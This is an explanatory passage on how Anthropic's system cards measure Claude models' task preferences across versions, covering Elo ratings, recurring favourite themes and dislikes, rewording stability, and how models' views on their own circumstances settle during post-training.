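Anthropic measures another kind of preference in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. For the Claude Mythos Preview card in April 2026, Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, most of them based on real requests to Claude. It offered models two tasks at a time, told them to complete the one they preferred, and calculated Elo ratings from 50 rounds of choices. A separate model scored each task for qualities such as difficulty, harmlessness and agency (how much freedom the task gave the model).

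Anthropic tested how stable Mythos Preview's ratings were by rewording the instructions. Under most wordings, the ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89, but when the model was asked to choose the most helpful task, they correlated at only 0.48 with its usual preferences. Two versions of Claude could therefore differ noticeably in their ratings just because Anthropic worded the question differently for each.

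For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, dated September 1, Anthropic used 3,640 tasks and added a more controlled test. It wrote sets of tasks that differed in one quality, such as how much was at stake, and measured how the model's choices changed with it. The table combines the themes Anthropic found among each model's 20 highest-rated tasks in the two cards.

| Theme | Models with it among their top tasks |
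|---|---|
| Urgent or high-stakes help | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Debugging | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 |
| AI introspection or alignment | Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 |
| Imaginary worlds or invented languages | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Mythos 5 |

The models' dislikes recur most reliably. Every model's lowest-rated tasks involved harming people, for example through revenge, sabotage or harassment. In the controlled test, harmfulness had the largest consistent effect. Anthropic trains all its models to avoid such tasks, so this agreement is expected.

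Likes vary more between versions. Sonnet 5 kept Sonnet 4.6's liking for urgent debugging and ethical dilemmas, but Opus 5 did not show Opus 4.6's liking for high-stakes tasks. In the controlled test, Anthropic found that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 preferred inventing something to reproducing existing knowledge, and liked having a say in the outcome. Earlier models and Sonnet 5 mostly lacked these preferences. Mythos 5.1 liked high-stakes tasks about as much as Sonnet 5 did, and more than Mythos 5 did.

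Invented languages dropped out of the top twenty tasks with Mythos 5.1, but the underlying change may be small. Twenty tasks are about half a percent of the total, so a slight fall in rating can remove a theme from the list. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview liked inventing music, mathematics or ecosystems just as much as languages, and was much less interested when the task was only to write a simple vocabulary list. Its apparent taste for languages was mostly a taste for complex and novel work, which a successor could keep while choosing different examples.

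Mythos 5.1 also resembled its predecessor when it had to choose between changes to its own circumstances, such as being able to end conversations, and being more helpful to users. Anthropic ranked the changes by how much each model favoured them. Mythos 5.1's ranking agreed with Mythos 5's at 0.93 and with Opus 5's at 0.92, but with those of three other Claude models at only 0.48 to 0.82. Anthropic suggests that stable documents such as Claude's constitution may explain why its recent models are so similar in these tests, but doesn't know what caused the remaining differences.

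Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share an underlying model, so we can compare the two kinds of preference. From version 5 to 5.1, the preferences over tasks stayed largely the same, while the one-word answers moved clearly toward the common ones. The comparison is rough because the two tests have no common scale, but the difference is what we should expect if Anthropic's character training maintains a liking for creative work and nothing maintains one-word answers such as "gouda".

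Some preferences also settle during training. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 the same 41 questions about its circumstances at regular intervals during post-training. Its views settled early, whereas a few of Opus 5's had switched between leaning yes and leaning no. The questions covered subjects such as consent and retirement, on which the constitution gives more guidance than on food.

Anthropic has since published a card for Opus 5.5, on September 22, and announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the welfare assessment in the card for the 5.2 models "contained few surprises". This hints at continuity but doesn't measure task preferences. Parikh finished collecting answers in early October, so the census can't show whether Fable 5.2 went back to less common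 answers or stayed close to Fable 5.1.
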